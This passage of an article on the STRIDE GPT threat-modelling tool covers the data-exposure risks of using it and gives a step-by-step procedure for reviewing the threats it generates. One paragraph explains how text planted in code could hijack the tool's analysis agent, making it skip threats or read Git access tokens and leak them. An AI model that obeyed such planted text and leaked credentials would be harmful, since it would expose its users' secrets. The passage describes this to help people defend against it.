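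### Risks from the tool itself

Generating a threat model requires information that a company would hide from an attacker. STRIDE GPT does not store application details, but it sends every description a user enters to the model provider as part of a prompt. When an agent analyses the code, the files it reads also go to the provider. The company's agreement with the provider governs how the provider handles this data.

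Adams advises against using his hosted demonstration for production work. A company can run the tool on its own machines, but the tool still sends prompts elsewhere unless the model runs on those machines too. A much smaller local model may give worse answers, as the small open models did on the 5G threats. The web page also loads its diagram editor from an outside site unless the company sets up its own copy.

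The finished threat model is also sensitive. Adams would limit access to the developers and the threat modelling team, while insisting that a system should withstand an attacker who has read its threat model. That is a sound design aim, but a report that lists unrepaired flaws by file and line number could help an attacker, so a team should protect it at least until they have fixed the flaws.

Text planted in the code can make the agent overlook a threat, and until STRIDE GPT version 0.20 it could also have led the agent to stored credentials. GitHub's standard step for copying code into an automated build writes an access token, a kind of temporary password, into a settings file in the hidden ".git" folder. Some copies of a repository also hold a token in the saved address they were copied from. According to the release notes, the agent's file tools could read these tokens. A hijacked agent,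 or just a thorough one, could have sent a token to the model provider or copied it into the report.

In version 0.20, the tools reject any path inside the folders of three version-control systems, including paths that reach them through a link elsewhere in the code. The search tool used to check only the folder where a search began, but now checks every file. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so a comment written to persuade the agent cannot bypass them. They do not protect passwords left in ordinary source files, which the agent has to read.

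The release notes also record two faults in the handling of users' API keys. Until version 0.18.1, the command-line program could send a user's OpenAI or Anthropic key to the address of a locally run model. Version 0.20 fixed a fault that could attach one provider's key to a request meant for another. Updating to version 0.20 or later avoids both faults, and a spending limit on each key would reduce the cost of a similar one.

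### A review procedure

The half a day that Adams allows for checking comes to roughly ten minutes per threat for a list of 24.

1. Decide what may leave the company before running the tool, and choose where the model runs accordingly. Give the agent a copy of the code without passwords or keys, because the version 0.20 repair covers only version-control folders.
2. Correct the diagram and write down the team's own threats before anyone opens the generated list. Deciding first reduces over-reliance, and the diagram is where the support assistant's missing writer came to light.
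3. Write down the assumptions, confirm that they are true, and test each generated threat against them. Do not leave this to a chatbot, since ChatGPT accepted threats that the assumptions ruled out.
4. Compare the parts of the system that the report covers with a list of the company's own services. An earlier version of STRIDE GPT missed whole services when it analysed crAPI.
5. For each entry, trace how the attack would happen and ask whether the description names the flaw, gives a reason to care and fits the system. Rewrite or drop those that fail. Look for further consequences under other STRIDE letters too, because the best accuracy on the 5G threats was 72%, as Carleton University reports.
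6. Add what is missing, starting with accidents, combinations of parts and threats that depend on how the organisation works. The tools that Mollaeefar and colleagues tested were weakest on expert-level threats.
7. Choose a response to each threat and give it an owner. Adams describes teams that open one ticket for the threat and another for its control, which they can then test. If the response is to accept the risk, the person who would answer for the loss should sign it and record the reason, because the model does not know how much risk the organisation accepts.
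8. Reopen the threat model when an assumption changes. If the shop stops checking reviews before publication, or gives the assistant its refund tool, threats that the team rightly dismissed may become real.
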